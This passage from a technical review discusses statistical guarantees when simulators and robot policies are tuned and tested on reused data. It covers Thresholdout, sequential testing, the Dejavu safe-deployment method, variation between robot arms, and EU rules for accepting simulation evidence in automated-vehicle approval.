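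One solution is to limit how much the developers learn from each check. If all the answers so far fit into $k$ bits, there are at most $2^k$ possible sets of answers, and so at most $2^k$ models the developers could try next. If each of those models had a chance $\beta$ of passing by luck, the chance that the one they actually try passes by luck is at most $2^k\beta$.

An engineer can use this argument to protect the previous section's stored measurements of the gap between simulator and robot. Akella and colleagues' bound needed 90 sampled steps there for 95 per cent coverage at 99 per cent confidence. Suppose the engineer sets a limit on the gap in advance, tunes the simulator on other data, and learns only whether all the stored gaps are below the limit. Each simulator can depend on the earlier pass or fail answers, so there is one possible simulator at the first check, two at the second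 and four at the third, which makes 1,023 over ten checks. If the engineer stops at the first pass, every earlier answer was a fail, so there are only ten possible simulators.

| How the engineer checks simulators | Sampled steps needed |
|---|---|
| One simulator | 90 |
| Up to ten, same samples, stopping at the first pass | 135 |
| Ten, same samples, continuing after a pass | 225 |
| Ten, new samples each time | 1,350 |

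Reusing the samples therefore works well if the engineer sees only pass or fail. If each check instead shows the engineer the largest gap to three digits, it has about 1,000 possible answers, and the same argument requires about 1,300 samples. Reuse would then save almost nothing over collecting new samples for each simulator.

Dwork and colleagues also propose Thresholdout, which can give numerical answers. An engineer might ask for a simulator's average error on the recordings, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Thresholdout compares the average on the tuning recordings with the average on the holdout recordings. If the two are close, it returns the tuning average, so the engineer learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout average with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, it returns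 no more answers.

The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) calls this condition a limitation, because the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the holdout size.

For robotics, the amount of data is a more immediate problem. Suppose an engineer wants ten answers that are all within 0.1 of the truth, with 95 per cent confidence. If the engineer fixes the ten questions in advance, a standard bound requires about 300 independent samples. If later questions can depend on earlier answers, the Thresholdout theorem requires about a million, even with the smallest possible budget. The theorem's constants come from its proof and may be far larger than necessary, but an engineer can't claim the guarantee with less data.

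Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, look for a method that works with smaller test sets. Several of them work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which was considering how to let manufacturers update machine-learning medical software. In their setup, the developer learns only whether each update passed, so there are $2^T-1$ possible updates in $T$ rounds. A Bonferroni correction over all of them would be valid but would reject many good updates.

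Feng and colleagues improve on this by giving each possible test a share of the total permitted error and, when an update passes, moving its share to later tests. This is legitimate because the guarantee limits the chance of approving even one bad update. If the approval was correct, the test didn't use its share, and if it was wrong, the error that the guarantee counts has already happened. They gain further power from the similarity between successive updates, since two nearly identical models don't provide two independent chances of passing by luck.

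One study simulated a developer who deliberately tried to overfit a test set of 100 cases over 50 updates. The starting model was already the best possible, so no update could improve it. Testing each update at the usual 10 per cent error level led to at least one wrong approval in 75 per cent of simulations. By the end, the tests suggested that the model's chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one had risen by at least 0.02, although it had fallen by 0.025 on average. All the corrected methods kept the chance of a wrong approval to 10 per cent.

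In a second simulation, most of the 15 updates were real improvements. The full Bonferroni correction approved about two of them. Passing on the allowances raised this to 4.5, and the two methods that also used similarity approved 5 and 5.5. The methods ranked in the same order on hospital data, where the models predicted dangerous drops in blood pressure.

An engineer checking simulators could use the same approach, but would have to look only at the pass-or-fail result. If the engineer also watches how the simulated arm misses the recorded path and fixes that miss, the pass-or-fail calculation no longer applies.

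### Testing a new policy on the old policy's runs

Recordings of one policy usually can't show how another would have behaved unless the recorded policy chose its actions partly at random. Suppose a robot's current policy takes a corner wide in 80 per cent of runs and tight in 20 per cent, and a candidate policy that has never run would take it wide in 60 per cent and tight in 40 per cent. The robot hits something in 1 per cent of wide turns and 6 per cent of tight ones. The engineer can count every recorded wide turn as three quarters of a run (0.6/0.8) and every tight one as two runs (0.4/0.2). The weighted collision rate is then 3 per cent, which is the rate the candidate would have.

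This technique is called importance sampling. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh used it in 2015 for high-confidence policy improvement (HCPI). According to *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021), HCPI trains a new policy on one part of the recordings and tests it on the other. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) gives the safety requirement that the chance of proposing a policy that performs below a chosen level be at most $\delta$, however anyone tunes the algorithm's settings.

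Practical versions often relax this requirement. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) uses a t-test, which needs less data but assumes that averages follow a roughly normal distribution. Policies that pass are only "semi-safe" because the assumption may be false. The version of HCPI in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) mixes the new policy with the old one in eleven proportions, calculates a lower bound on each mixture's performance from the same test data, and returns the mixture with the highest bound. This again picks the best of several versions, so each bound would need to allow for the other ten.

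Tangri and Calliess developed Dejavu for policies trained in simulation. A policy already known to be safe, the baseline, keeps running on the real system, which they call the production environment. Dejavu uses the baseline's runs to decide whether a candidate may replace it. For a run with states $s_t$, actions $a_t$ and costs $c_t$, the weighted cost is

$$C_\rho=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\Big(\prod_{i\le t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}\Big)c_t ,$$

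where $\pi$ is the baseline and $\tilde\pi$ the candidate. Averaged over the baseline's runs, this equals the candidate's expected cost on the real system. The simulator appears nowhere in the formula, so a bad simulator can't make the estimate wrong. It can only produce bad candidates, which the test should reject.

"Safe" here means that the expected discounted cost is below a limit, but this does not by itself limit the probability of failure. In the experiments the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, so a collision at step 500 counts less than 1 per cent as much as one at the start.

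### Checking at any time, for any number of updates

An ordinary confidence bound is valid for a number of runs chosen in advance. If an engineer keeps checking and stops as soon as the result looks good, the true error rate is higher than stated. Dejavu avoids this with a bound that works like a series of bets. Let $Y_n$ be the weighted cost of run $n$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $m$ be the cost limit on the same scale. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of $K_0=1$ and bets that costs will be below $m$:

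$$K_n=K_{n-1}\big(1+\lambda_n\,(m-Y_n)\big).$$

The size of each bet, $\lambda_n$, can depend only on earlier runs. If the candidate's true average cost is $m$ or higher, the capital is not expected to grow, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. Dejavu accepts the candidate when the capital reaches that level. Because the guarantee holds at every point in the test, the engineer can check after each batch of runs and stop at any time.

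For example, to show with 95 per cent confidence that a policy fails in fewer than 5 per cent of runs, using a test with no importance weights, the capital has to reach 20. Dejavu limits bets to half the largest possible size. If the gambler always bets that much, each success raises the capital by about 2.6 per cent and each failure halves it. The capital reaches 20 after 116 successes in a row, and each failure adds about 27 to the number of successes needed. Betting the largest possible amount would need only 59 successes, the same as the standard test, but a single failure would reduce the capital to zero.

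Dejavu also limits the chance that any policy in an unlimited series of updates is unsafe. It divides the total permitted error into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, which add up to 1. When a candidate passes, the share used for its test goes to the next test, as in Feng and colleagues' method. When a candidate fails, the baseline stays in place and its runs can be reused to test the next candidate. Dejavu reserves part of each share for these later tests before it collects any runs.

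The experiments allowed a total error of 7.5 per cent for the updates, plus 2.5 per cent for the chance that the first policy was already unsafe. The first test had an error level of about 1.9 per cent. The next test's error level would be 2.7 per cent after a pass and 0.9 per cent after a rejection.

### What Dejavu allows an engineer to tune

The guarantee assumes that nobody has trained or chosen the candidate policy using production data or test outcomes from the current baseline. Otherwise, the same chance results could affect both tuning and testing. Suppose the baseline's recorded tight turns happen to include unusually few collisions. A simulator fitted to those runs would make tight turns look safe, so the candidate would take more of them. When Dejavu reweighted the same runs, it would find the same low collision rate and approve the candidate.

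| Information used to tune the simulator | Allowed for the next candidate? |
|---|---|
| Runs of policies that an update has already replaced | Yes |
| Results of tests made before the current policy took over | Yes |
| Runs of the current policy | No |
| The fact that a test against the current policy's runs failed | No |

The assumption therefore rules out SimOpt in its usual form, which records runs of the latest policy, uses them to retune the simulator and trains a replacement. The engineer could still tune the simulator with recordings of the previous policy. Once policy B has replaced policy A, Dejavu no longer uses A's runs as test data, so they can help to tune the simulator that trains the candidate to replace B.

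The rule also covers informal knowledge. If an engineer sees the robot clip the edge of a table while running the current policy and then moves the table in the simulator, the next candidate depends on production data. The same is true if the engineer makes the next candidate more cautious because the last one narrowly failed its test.

If the simulator is so optimistic that every candidate fails, the engineer never retires the current policy and so can't use its runs to find out what is wrong. One solution is to choose a series of candidates in advance, each trained with a stricter limit in simulation than the last. The test results then determine only how many candidates the engineer has to try. Separate calibration runs with a different policy would also satisfy the assumption, but someone would have to make sure those runs were safe.

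Another option is to set aside some of the current policy's runs for tuning and test only on the rest, as HCPI does. The assumption as written rules this out, but the proof requires the candidate to be independent only of the runs used in the test, so a split made in advance should preserve the guarantee.

### How Dejavu performed

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks with 20 random seeds each. The production environment was also a simulator, which they made different from the training simulator.

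| Task | What incurs a cost | How production differed from training | Production steps used | Weight kept after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | Running faster than 3.21 m/s | Motor gain 10–30% higher, mass and damping the same or lower | 9.57 million | 0.80 |
| PointGoal | Entering a hazard | Similar changes, plus a delay of one step | 8.65 million | 0.92 |
| IcyLake | Stepping on an icy tile | 30–40% success setting instead of 50% | 0.80 million | 0.98 |

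The training simulator for PointGoal left out the delay, which is the same kind of structural error as the braking cart's. Because the training simulators stayed the same throughout, the experiments didn't test the delayed form of tuning that the assumption allows.

Tangri and Calliess report that Dejavu met its lifetime guarantee on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. A method that trained directly in production earned the most reward but often deployed policies over the cost limit. However, 20 seeds are too few to confirm the guarantee that the probability of a violation is at most 10 per cent. Even 20 seeds without a violation would be compatible with a probability of up to 13.9 per cent, as would 20 successes on a robot.

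HCPI was also safe but hardly improved on the first policy. In each round, it collected 320 production rollouts, trained a candidate on 64 of them and tested it on the other 256. Each test had its own 7.5 per cent error allowance, and the production budget covered about 30 rounds on the two larger tasks. The allowances add up to more than 100 per cent, so HCPI had no useful guarantee over the whole series. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Dejavu's test, because HCPI's candidates came from a few real rollouts while Dejavu's came from millions of simulated steps.

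SPiDR, which penalises actions where simulated worlds disagree, stayed within the limits but earned less reward than Dejavu. The results list SPiDR as using no production data, but the count of production steps leaves out the trials Tangri and Calliess ran to tune its penalty for each production environment. They tried four or five values on three production seeds each. Among the values that broke the limit on the fewest seeds, they kept the one with the highest reward. SPiDR's good safety record is therefore partly a result of this selection. Dejavu didn't need this tuning, since its main settings came from a separate benchmark.

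### Where Dejavu's guarantee runs out

Importance weights multiply at every step. If a candidate is 5 per cent more likely than the baseline to choose each of 100 actions, the run's weight is about 131, and a few such runs can dominate the average. Dejavu's proof requires a known upper limit on the weights. In the experiments, the method cut off any weight above about 2.7 and, to keep weights small, penalised candidates for differing from the baseline.

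Cutting off large weights makes a candidate look safer than it is. The last column of the table shows how much weight remained on average, which would be 1 if the assumption held. The assumption therefore failed to some extent on all three tasks, so strictly the theorem doesn't cover these experiments. For HalfCheetahVelocity, a loss of 20 per cent at every step could hide up to 20 units of cost, compared with a limit of 5. The actual error is probably much smaller, because the early steps count most and the weights have had less time to drift apart by then. Separate evaluation runs also supported the safety results.

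The method also needs a lot of data. The expected number of rollouts before a candidate passes is at least

$$2\ln\!\Big(\frac1{\alpha_k}\Big)\frac{\Gamma}{s},$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the error level of the test, $s$ is how far the candidate's expected cost is below the limit, and $\Gamma$ is the difference between the largest possible weighted cost and the limit. For HalfCheetahVelocity, $\Gamma$ is about 267. A candidate with a cost of 4, against the limit of 5, would need at least 2,100 rollouts on average in the first test. The experiments allowed 1,024 per test, so Dejavu would probably reject this candidate even though it is safe. A more accurate simulator can help here by producing candidates that are further below the limit.

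Dejavu used about 9,600 rollouts of 1,000 steps each on this task. A robot taking 20 steps per second would have to run continuously for five and a half days to collect them. That may be reasonable for a fleet of warehouse robots already doing useful work, but the hardware studies tuned their simulators with only a handful of rollouts.

Dejavu also assumes that runs are independent, that they start from the same distribution of conditions, and that the system's behaviour doesn't change. A machine that operates without resets breaks the first two assumptions, and one that wears out breaks the third. If a joint loosened in June, runs recorded in January are a poor guide to the robot's current behaviour.

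### Fresh trials on another arm

In *SPACE*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026) measured how much two robots of the same model can differ. They used two Franka Research 3 arms, one built in 2022 and the other in 2024, with the same controller and settings for inertia and gravity. They recorded the commands for one movement on one arm and replayed them 50 times. The average position error was 6.3 millimetres on that arm and 32.6 millimetres on the other.

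The difference had a large effect on a policy that had learned from 50 demonstrations on Robot 1 to lift a box from the floor onto a desk. In 50 trials on each robot, the policy succeeded 98 per cent of the time on Robot 1 and 18 per cent on Robot 2. From the Robot 1 trials alone, an engineer could correctly say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability on that robot was below about 9 per cent, yet the policy failed 82 per cent of the time on Robot 2.

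Lee and colleagues suggest wear, manufacturing differences and small differences in set-up, such as cable tension, as causes. With only two arms, they can't tell how much each cause contributed. The policy learned by imitating recorded commands, without domain randomisation, so a policy trained on many randomised simulations might work better despite these differences. But tuning can reduce that advantage if it narrows the randomisation distribution around one arm. New trials on that arm would then test the policy on the machine that suits it best.

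Changing the conditions on a single arm can lower the success rate just as much. When the team added metal to the box, raising its weight from 90 to 530 grams, the same policy's success rate fell to zero. Making the controller 50 per cent stiffer also reduced it to zero, and halving the stiffness reduced it to 25 per cent. Even a safety claim for one arm therefore has to specify the load and controller settings, and engineers need to repeat the tests if these change.

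A short calibration on each arm recovered most of the lost performance. In SPACE, the policy predicts how far the gripper should move, and a small linear model converts this into commands for that arm. Fitting the model takes about a minute of random movement, and the model keeps adjusting during use. With this method, the success rate on Robot 2 was 84 per cent.

The continuous adjustment could create a new hazard. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the same displacement can involve different forces. If an obstacle stops the arm completely, the published update rule increases the commands, as it would if they were too weak. Each command is the sum of a part proportional to the requested movement and an adjustable offset. While the requested movement stays the same, each blocked step raises the offset by 20 per cent of the proportional part, so five blocked steps raise it by the full proportional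 part. The experiments measured task success, not contact force, so they don't show whether other parts of the controller would limit the force.

For a claim about a whole fleet, the number of robots tested matters as well as the number of trials. Suppose that one arm in ten has a fault that makes a policy fail in 20 per cent of runs, and the other arms never fail. The failure probability across the fleet is 2 per cent. An engineer who runs 3,000 trials on one randomly chosen arm has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures and concluding that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. With 100 trials on each of 30 randomly chosen arms, the chance of seeing no failures is about 4 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 90 per cent of arms meet a standard, an engineer would have to test 29 randomly chosen arms and find that all of them meet it.

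## Surveys of practice and rules for accepting simulation evidence

Anyone deciding whether to accept a safety claim needs to know which real data were used to tune the simulator and which were used to test it. Automated driving is a good field for studying both common practice and formal rules, because it has a large literature on the reality gap and its regulators already accept some simulated tests.

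### How driving researchers check their simulators

In May 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of peer-reviewed research, for work on the reality gap in tests of automated driving. The search returned 4,195 publications from 2018 onwards. They removed 1,009 because they could not verify the peer review, and most of the others because they were off topic, which left 235 studies. Three reviewers first coded ten pilot studies independently, with an agreement of 0.79, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They read and discussed the next 91 studies together, then divided up the rest and discussed only the unclear ones, so some misclassifications probably remain.

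For each study, they recorded how the proposed approach worked and, separately, the "evaluation reference", meaning what the researchers compared it with. They split both into six components: the road, the other road users, the sensing, the car's estimate of its own position, the car's motion, and the control software with its hardware. For example, a team might build a simulated street from recorded drives and then check it against a physical car. That team uses real data in two roles, which a single label such as "tested with real data" would not distinguish.

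| Share of all components | In the approach | In the evaluation reference |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 12.5% | 39.0% |
| Simulated | 41.1% | 9.3% |
| Absent | 28.2% | 47.6% |
| Mixed or in between | 18.2% | 4.1% |

Researchers therefore use real content much more for checking simulators than for building them. Real content includes old recordings as well as live driving. In 55 studies, the reference had real content in all three of its main parts (scene, sensing and control), and 50 of those studies involved experiments with a physical vehicle or other hardware.

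Of the 235 studies, 76 per cent try to reduce the reality gap and 94 per cent report some procedure for validating their approach or measuring the gap. But these procedures vary a lot, and only 132 studies compare simulation with reality directly or under matched conditions. Of the 103 studies that try to reduce the gap without also measuring it, 45 make such a comparison and 15 have no substantive evaluation. Lambertenghi and colleagues also sorted the metrics into four families: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Sixty-one studies use metrics from at least two families, and three use all four. Only 34 report a safety outcome, such as the collision rate or the time left before a collision.

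The study does not count how often researchers used the same real data for building and for checking, and this cannot be worked out from its categories. A general-purpose simulator still counts as "simulated" after someone has calibrated it with real measurements. Other labels record whether the approach and the reference each used a real dataset, but not whether they used the same one. Outsiders would often struggle to find out, since 188 of the 235 studies report no public code, data or other material. The 94 per cent therefore cannot be read as the share of studies that tested on independent data.

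Lambertenghi and colleagues explicitly say that researchers should keep evaluation data separate from the data used to train or calibrate either the policy or the simulator. Their sample has little to do with adaptive randomisation, though. Only 13 of the studies adapt driving policies or control models for transfer to a real vehicle, and five of those calibrate vehicle dynamics or a controller.

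They also call for benchmarks that publish a full table of passes and failures in paired tests, because a simulator can agree well with reality overall and still miss most of the failures. Suppose an engineer runs 100 tests both in simulation and on the road:

| | Passes on the road | Fails on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 90 | 4 |
| Fails in simulation | 5 | 1 |

The simulator predicted only one of the five real failures, even though its results matched the road tests in 91 cases out of 100 and its failure rate was close to the real one, at 6 per cent compared with 5 per cent. Someone who tuned it to match the overall failure rate would therefore have no reason to change anything.

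### Do the rules require separate data?

Before a manufacturer can sell a type of vehicle in the European Union, an authority has to approve it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how approval works for fully automated vehicles that drive within a predefined area, travel between fixed points or park themselves. Manufacturers can use simulation as part of their evidence, but they must show that the toolchain, meaning the models and software that produce the simulated tests, is credible.

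The authority assesses five properties: what the simulator can do and the risks of using it, how accurately it reproduces the target data, how sound its data and algorithms are, how much training its users need, and how well it suits the vehicle and its operating conditions. This assessment defines the envelope within which the manufacturer may use the simulator. For instance, if the evidence covers town driving at up to 50 kilometres per hour, the envelope would not normally extend to motorways.

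The regulation distinguishes calibration from the later check on the model's accuracy, but it is less clear on whether the two need different data. The clearest answer is in the Commission's Joint Research Centre guidance for manufacturers and approval authorities, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) write there that validation scenarios "should be different from the scenarios used to calibrate the simulation models", and they describe this as established good practice. The guidance is voluntary, so it does not by itself make separate scenarios compulsory.

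The recommendation also leaves several gaps, including how different the scenarios have to be. In the braking-cart example, a stop from 3.5 metres per second counts as a different scenario from the calibration stops at 4, but it barely shows the missing delay, which a stop from 1 metre per second would make obvious.

The recommendation covers the data used to calibrate the simulator but leaves out the data used to train or select the policy, which Lambertenghi and colleagues include. It also doesn't call for a second vehicle, so a manufacturer could follow it while calibrating and validating on the same car.

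A careful validation would use new runs in new scenarios. New runs show whether the simulator was fitted to noise, and new scenarios show whether the fit holds elsewhere. The guidance explicitly calls for only new scenarios.

Two documents from outside vehicle regulation are stricter. AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing that a machine-learned component is safe, keeps verification data away from developers during development so that they cannot learn informally which tests the model fails. For medical devices that use machine learning, regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom agreed in 2021 that training and test sets should be independent. The regulators name shared patients, data collection methods and sites as factors that can undermine this independence. For a robot, the equivalents would be the same arm, cameras and laboratory, all of which are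 shared when a simulator is tuned towards the test system.

In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light vehicles. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe separate UN guidelines on assessing automated driving, which recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the validation scenarios. The first recommendation alone would not guarantee an independent check, since a manufacturer could compare against runs it had already used for calibration.

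None of these vehicle rules binds makers of warehouse arms or four-legged robots. The European regulation applies only to passenger and goods vehicles, so a laboratory tuning a simulator for a robot arm can at most borrow its methods.

### Physical tests that the manufacturer does not choose

The European Commission requires the approval authority to carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, where these are relevant to the vehicle's operating conditions, so approval cannot be based on simulation alone. The tests include keeping in lane, following another vehicle, and avoiding a pedestrian crossing at 5 kilometres per hour or a cyclist crossing at 15. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target position and road curvature.

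This protects the evidence in a way a manufacturer's own validation cannot. If the authority picks the parameters late, nobody can have tuned the simulator or the driving software to those runs. A simulator error cannot change the result either, because the result depends only on whether the real vehicle hits the target.

However, these tests are far too short to measure rare failures. The lane-keeping test must last at least five minutes, and even 100 five-minute tests without a failure would total little more than eight hours of driving. The tests are also weaker evidence if the manufacturer fails one, retunes and tries again under the same conditions, for the reasons given in the previous section.

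Ciuffo and colleagues describe four degrees of reliance on simulation. At the lowest, engineers use it only to become familiar with the system. At the second, they use it to explore the system's behaviour and choose critical tests. At the third, simulated results count towards approval for part of the testing domain, and physical tests cover the rest. At the highest, simulated results replace physical certification tests. Because the regulation rules out approval by simulation alone, a manufacturer could reach the highest degree for some tests but not for the whole vehicle.

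Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, combines checks on the simulation model with physical tests. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that its procedure permits idealised perception, so the simulated car may be given correct information about its surroundings instead of having to detect them. A good result in such a simulation shows little about how often the real cameras would miss a pedestrian.

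### When a simulator agrees with reality

The regulation does not set a general accuracy threshold. Ciuffo and colleagues argue that there are too many kinds of virtual test for one set of thresholds to make sense, so the manufacturer has to justify its own. They accept graphs only as supporting evidence and also ask for numerical comparisons. Some of the measures they list can make a badly wrong simulator look accurate.

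One is the correlation between a simulated signal and a real one over time. With $y^{\text{sim}}_i$ and $y^{\text{real}}_i$ as the two signals at moment $i$, and bars for their averages, the guidance defines it as

$$r=\frac{\big|\sum_i (y^{\text{sim}}_i-\bar y^{\text{sim}})(y^{\text{real}}_i-\bar y^{\text{real}})\big|}{\sqrt{\sum_i (y^{\text{sim}}_i-\bar y^{\text{sim}})^2\;\sum_i (y^{\text{real}}_i-\bar y^{\text{real}})^2}} .$$

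The formula takes the absolute value of the numerator, so a simulated car that steers left whenever the real one steers right, by the same amount, would score a perfect 1, even though values near 1 are supposed to suggest good agreement. With or without the absolute value, correlation ignores differences of scale, so a simulator that makes the brakes 20 per cent too strong at every moment would also score 1.

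The Sprague–Geers metric, which the guidance also describes, would catch both errors. It measures the difference in size and the difference in shape separately:

$$d_M=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (y^{\text{sim}}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y^{\text{real}}_i)^2}}-1,\qquad d_P=\frac1\pi\arccos\frac{\sum_i y^{\text{sim}}_i\,y^{\text{real}}_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i (y^{\text{sim}}_i)^2\sum_i (y^{\text{real}}_i)^2}} .$$

The total error is $\sqrt{d_M^2+d_P^2}$. Brakes that are 20 per cent too strong give a $d_M$ of 0.2 and a $d_P$ of 0. Reversed steering gives a $d_M$ of 0 but a $d_P$ of 1, its largest possible value.

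Statistical tests can be misleading in a different way. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest starting from the assumption that the model is accurate and checking whether the data contradict it. For a simulator that always gives the same answer $\mu_0$, the test calculates

$$t=\frac{(\bar x-\mu_0)\sqrt N}{s},$$

where $\bar x$ is the average of $N$ real measurements and $s$ is their standard deviation. The simulator fails if $t$ is large enough. Suppose real stops from 3.5 metres per second vary with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, and the cart's simulator is wrong by 4 centimetres. With four real stops, $t$ would typically be about 1.6. The usual threshold for four measurements is 3.2, so the simulator passes. With 16 stops, $t$ would typically be about 3.2 and the threshold falls to 2.1, so the same simulator fails.

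A manufacturer that collects less data is therefore more likely to pass. Reversing the burden of proof would fix this. The manufacturer would state the largest acceptable error in advance and show, with a confidence interval or one of the bounds on the measured gap described earlier, that the real error is smaller. With little data, the interval would be wide and the simulator would not pass.

The guidance is more helpful on errors that cancel out. Ciuffo and colleagues want manufacturers to validate each part of the simulator separately as well as the complete toolchain. For the toolchain, they suggest replaying a recorded drive to compare the raw sensor data, replaying it again to compare what the car perceives, and finally letting the driving system control the simulated vehicle. For the cart, testing the brakes separately would reveal the delay that is hidden in a test of the whole stop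 from 4 metres per second.

The guidance also gives less credit to simulators that need heavy calibration. On one of its scales, the top level is for models based entirely on physics with little need for calibration. The bottom level includes purely empirical models, because they only fit data and provide little information outside its range. By this standard, a simulator that needs continual retuning would get less credit even if its latest match to real data is excellent.

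### Simulators retuned every few days

Validation applies to a particular version of a simulator. This is manageable if the manufacturer releases one new version a year, but an automatic process that retunes the simulator every three days would produce about 120.

Ciuffo and colleagues want manufacturers to archive and track the simulator versions used for approval, and to record what each set of real data was used for, such as validation. An authority could use these records to check for overlap between calibration and validation data. But the guidance exempts versions used only during development. A manufacturer might tune ten versions, check each against the same real drives and submit the best. The error allowance then has to cover all ten attempts, as explained in the previous section, but an authority that sees records for only the submitted version cannot adjust for the other nine.

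The guidance also includes a template, adapted from a NASA standard for models and simulations, for rating the changes between successive releases. A new or heavily changed model gets a low score, and a nearly identical model used in a nearly identical way gets the highest. It is unclear how this applies to parameters. Retuning the cart's friction made almost all the simulated collisions disappear, but it left the software unchanged, so a reviewer could reasonably call the new version nearly identical. Comparing only successive releases can also miss gradual drift. If each of 50 updates lowered the friction by 0.002, none would look important, but together they would lower it from 0.5 to 0.4.

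A better measure of a change's size is its effect on the predictions. An engineer could run a fixed set of simulated tests after every update and treat the update as a major change if any pass turned into a failure or the reverse. Annex VIII of EU Regulation 2018/858, the general law on vehicle approval, takes a similar approach by requiring manufacturers to report changes to a model that may invalidate its validation report. An automatic tuning process will not detect such changes unless an engineer has built in a check.

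Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that updating a simulator can make it more accurate in some conditions and less accurate in others. They want methods for identifying which claims an update affects, so that only the relevant tests are repeated and the other evidence is reused. They also want experiments that compare this selective retesting with repeating every test. The experiments would have to count both the physical tests that selective retesting avoided and the disagreements between simulation and reality that it missed.

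A complete repeat may be practical if each measurement is short. At 90 fresh single-step samples per version, the earlier figure for 95 per cent coverage, 120 versions would need 10,800 samples a year, or 30 hours of robot time at ten seconds per sample. Testing each version's new policy with 299 full rollouts would require about 36,000 in total, or about 600 hours at one minute each.

Another option is to keep two simulators. Engineers would use one only for training and retune it as often as they liked. They would freeze the other, validate it with separate data and use it only for safety evidence. The rules for approval evidence would then apply to a simulator that rarely changes. The frozen simulator would slowly become outdated as the real robot wore, so it would need occasional checks. If both copies came from the same original, they would share its structural errors, and agreement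 between them would be weak evidence that either matches the real robot.

### What monitoring in service can add

The European Commission defines in-service monitoring as collecting data from the manufacturer and other sources on how safely the automated driving system performs in the field. These data come from real vehicles in real conditions, so they don't depend on the accuracy of a simulator. But data on the most serious harms accumulate slowly.

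The regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an example of an acceptance criterion, and manufacturers may justify a different one. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below this. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would take more than eight years to accumulate those hours.

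Frequent updates make this much harder. If only the training simulator changes and the vehicles keep the same software, the hours continue to count. Once the vehicles start using a new policy from a retuned simulator, the earlier hours are evidence about the old policy. Suppose 10,000 vehicles get a new policy every three days, and each policy drives for 300,000 hours before it is replaced. Even with no deaths, those hours would show only that the policy's death rate was below one per 100,000 hours, which is a hundred times the example criterion.

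Larger fleets help, and European rules now allow them for driverless parking. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the 2022 rules. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), it removed earlier limits on vehicle numbers, which opened the way to mass production of these parking systems.

Fleet data are much more useful for checking how well a simulator predicts common events. If vehicles brake hard about once every 1,000 hours, 300,000 hours would include about 300 such events. That is enough to estimate the rate to within about 11 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, so a simulator that predicted half as many would clearly be wrong. A correct prediction would be weaker evidence, because the simulator could still be wrong about collisions.

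Engineers can safely use the same recordings for tuning and testing if they test first. They would freeze a version of the simulator, use it to predict the next three days of driving, compare the predictions with what happened, and only then use the recordings to tune the next version. This way, they would test each version on data they had not used to tune it. The drawback is that the results always apply to the version they are about to replace.

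Over time, though, these results would provide evidence about the tuning process itself. If 59 versions in a row met a fixed accuracy limit, engineers could say with 95 per cent confidence that the process produced an inadequate simulator less than 5 per cent of the time. At one version every three days, this would take about six months. The calculation assumes the results are independent and driving conditions do not change, which is doubtful for a fleet operating from summer into winter. It also covers only situations the fleet encountered under the policies it was running.

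The last point matters especially for simulators learned from fleet recordings. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that such a simulator may reproduce a recorded drive perfectly and still be wrong once the simulated car does something different. If the real car slowed down and another driver pulled in front of it, the recording does not show what that driver would have done had the car kept its speed. They cite Waymo's announcement of a simulator that generates data for several sensors, and recommend testing how learned simulators handle new viewpoints, the reactions of other road users, consistency over time and agreement between sensors.

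They also discuss documents from NVIDIA and Bosch, which relate the assessment of a simulator to the decision it has to support, and Waymo's method for setting acceptance criteria for collision-avoidance tests. They describe no case in which a company disclosed which fleet recordings it had used to tune a simulator and which it had used to test it. A useful disclosure would list the recordings used for each purpose, the date the company froze each version of the simulator, and every version it tried before the one it submitted.
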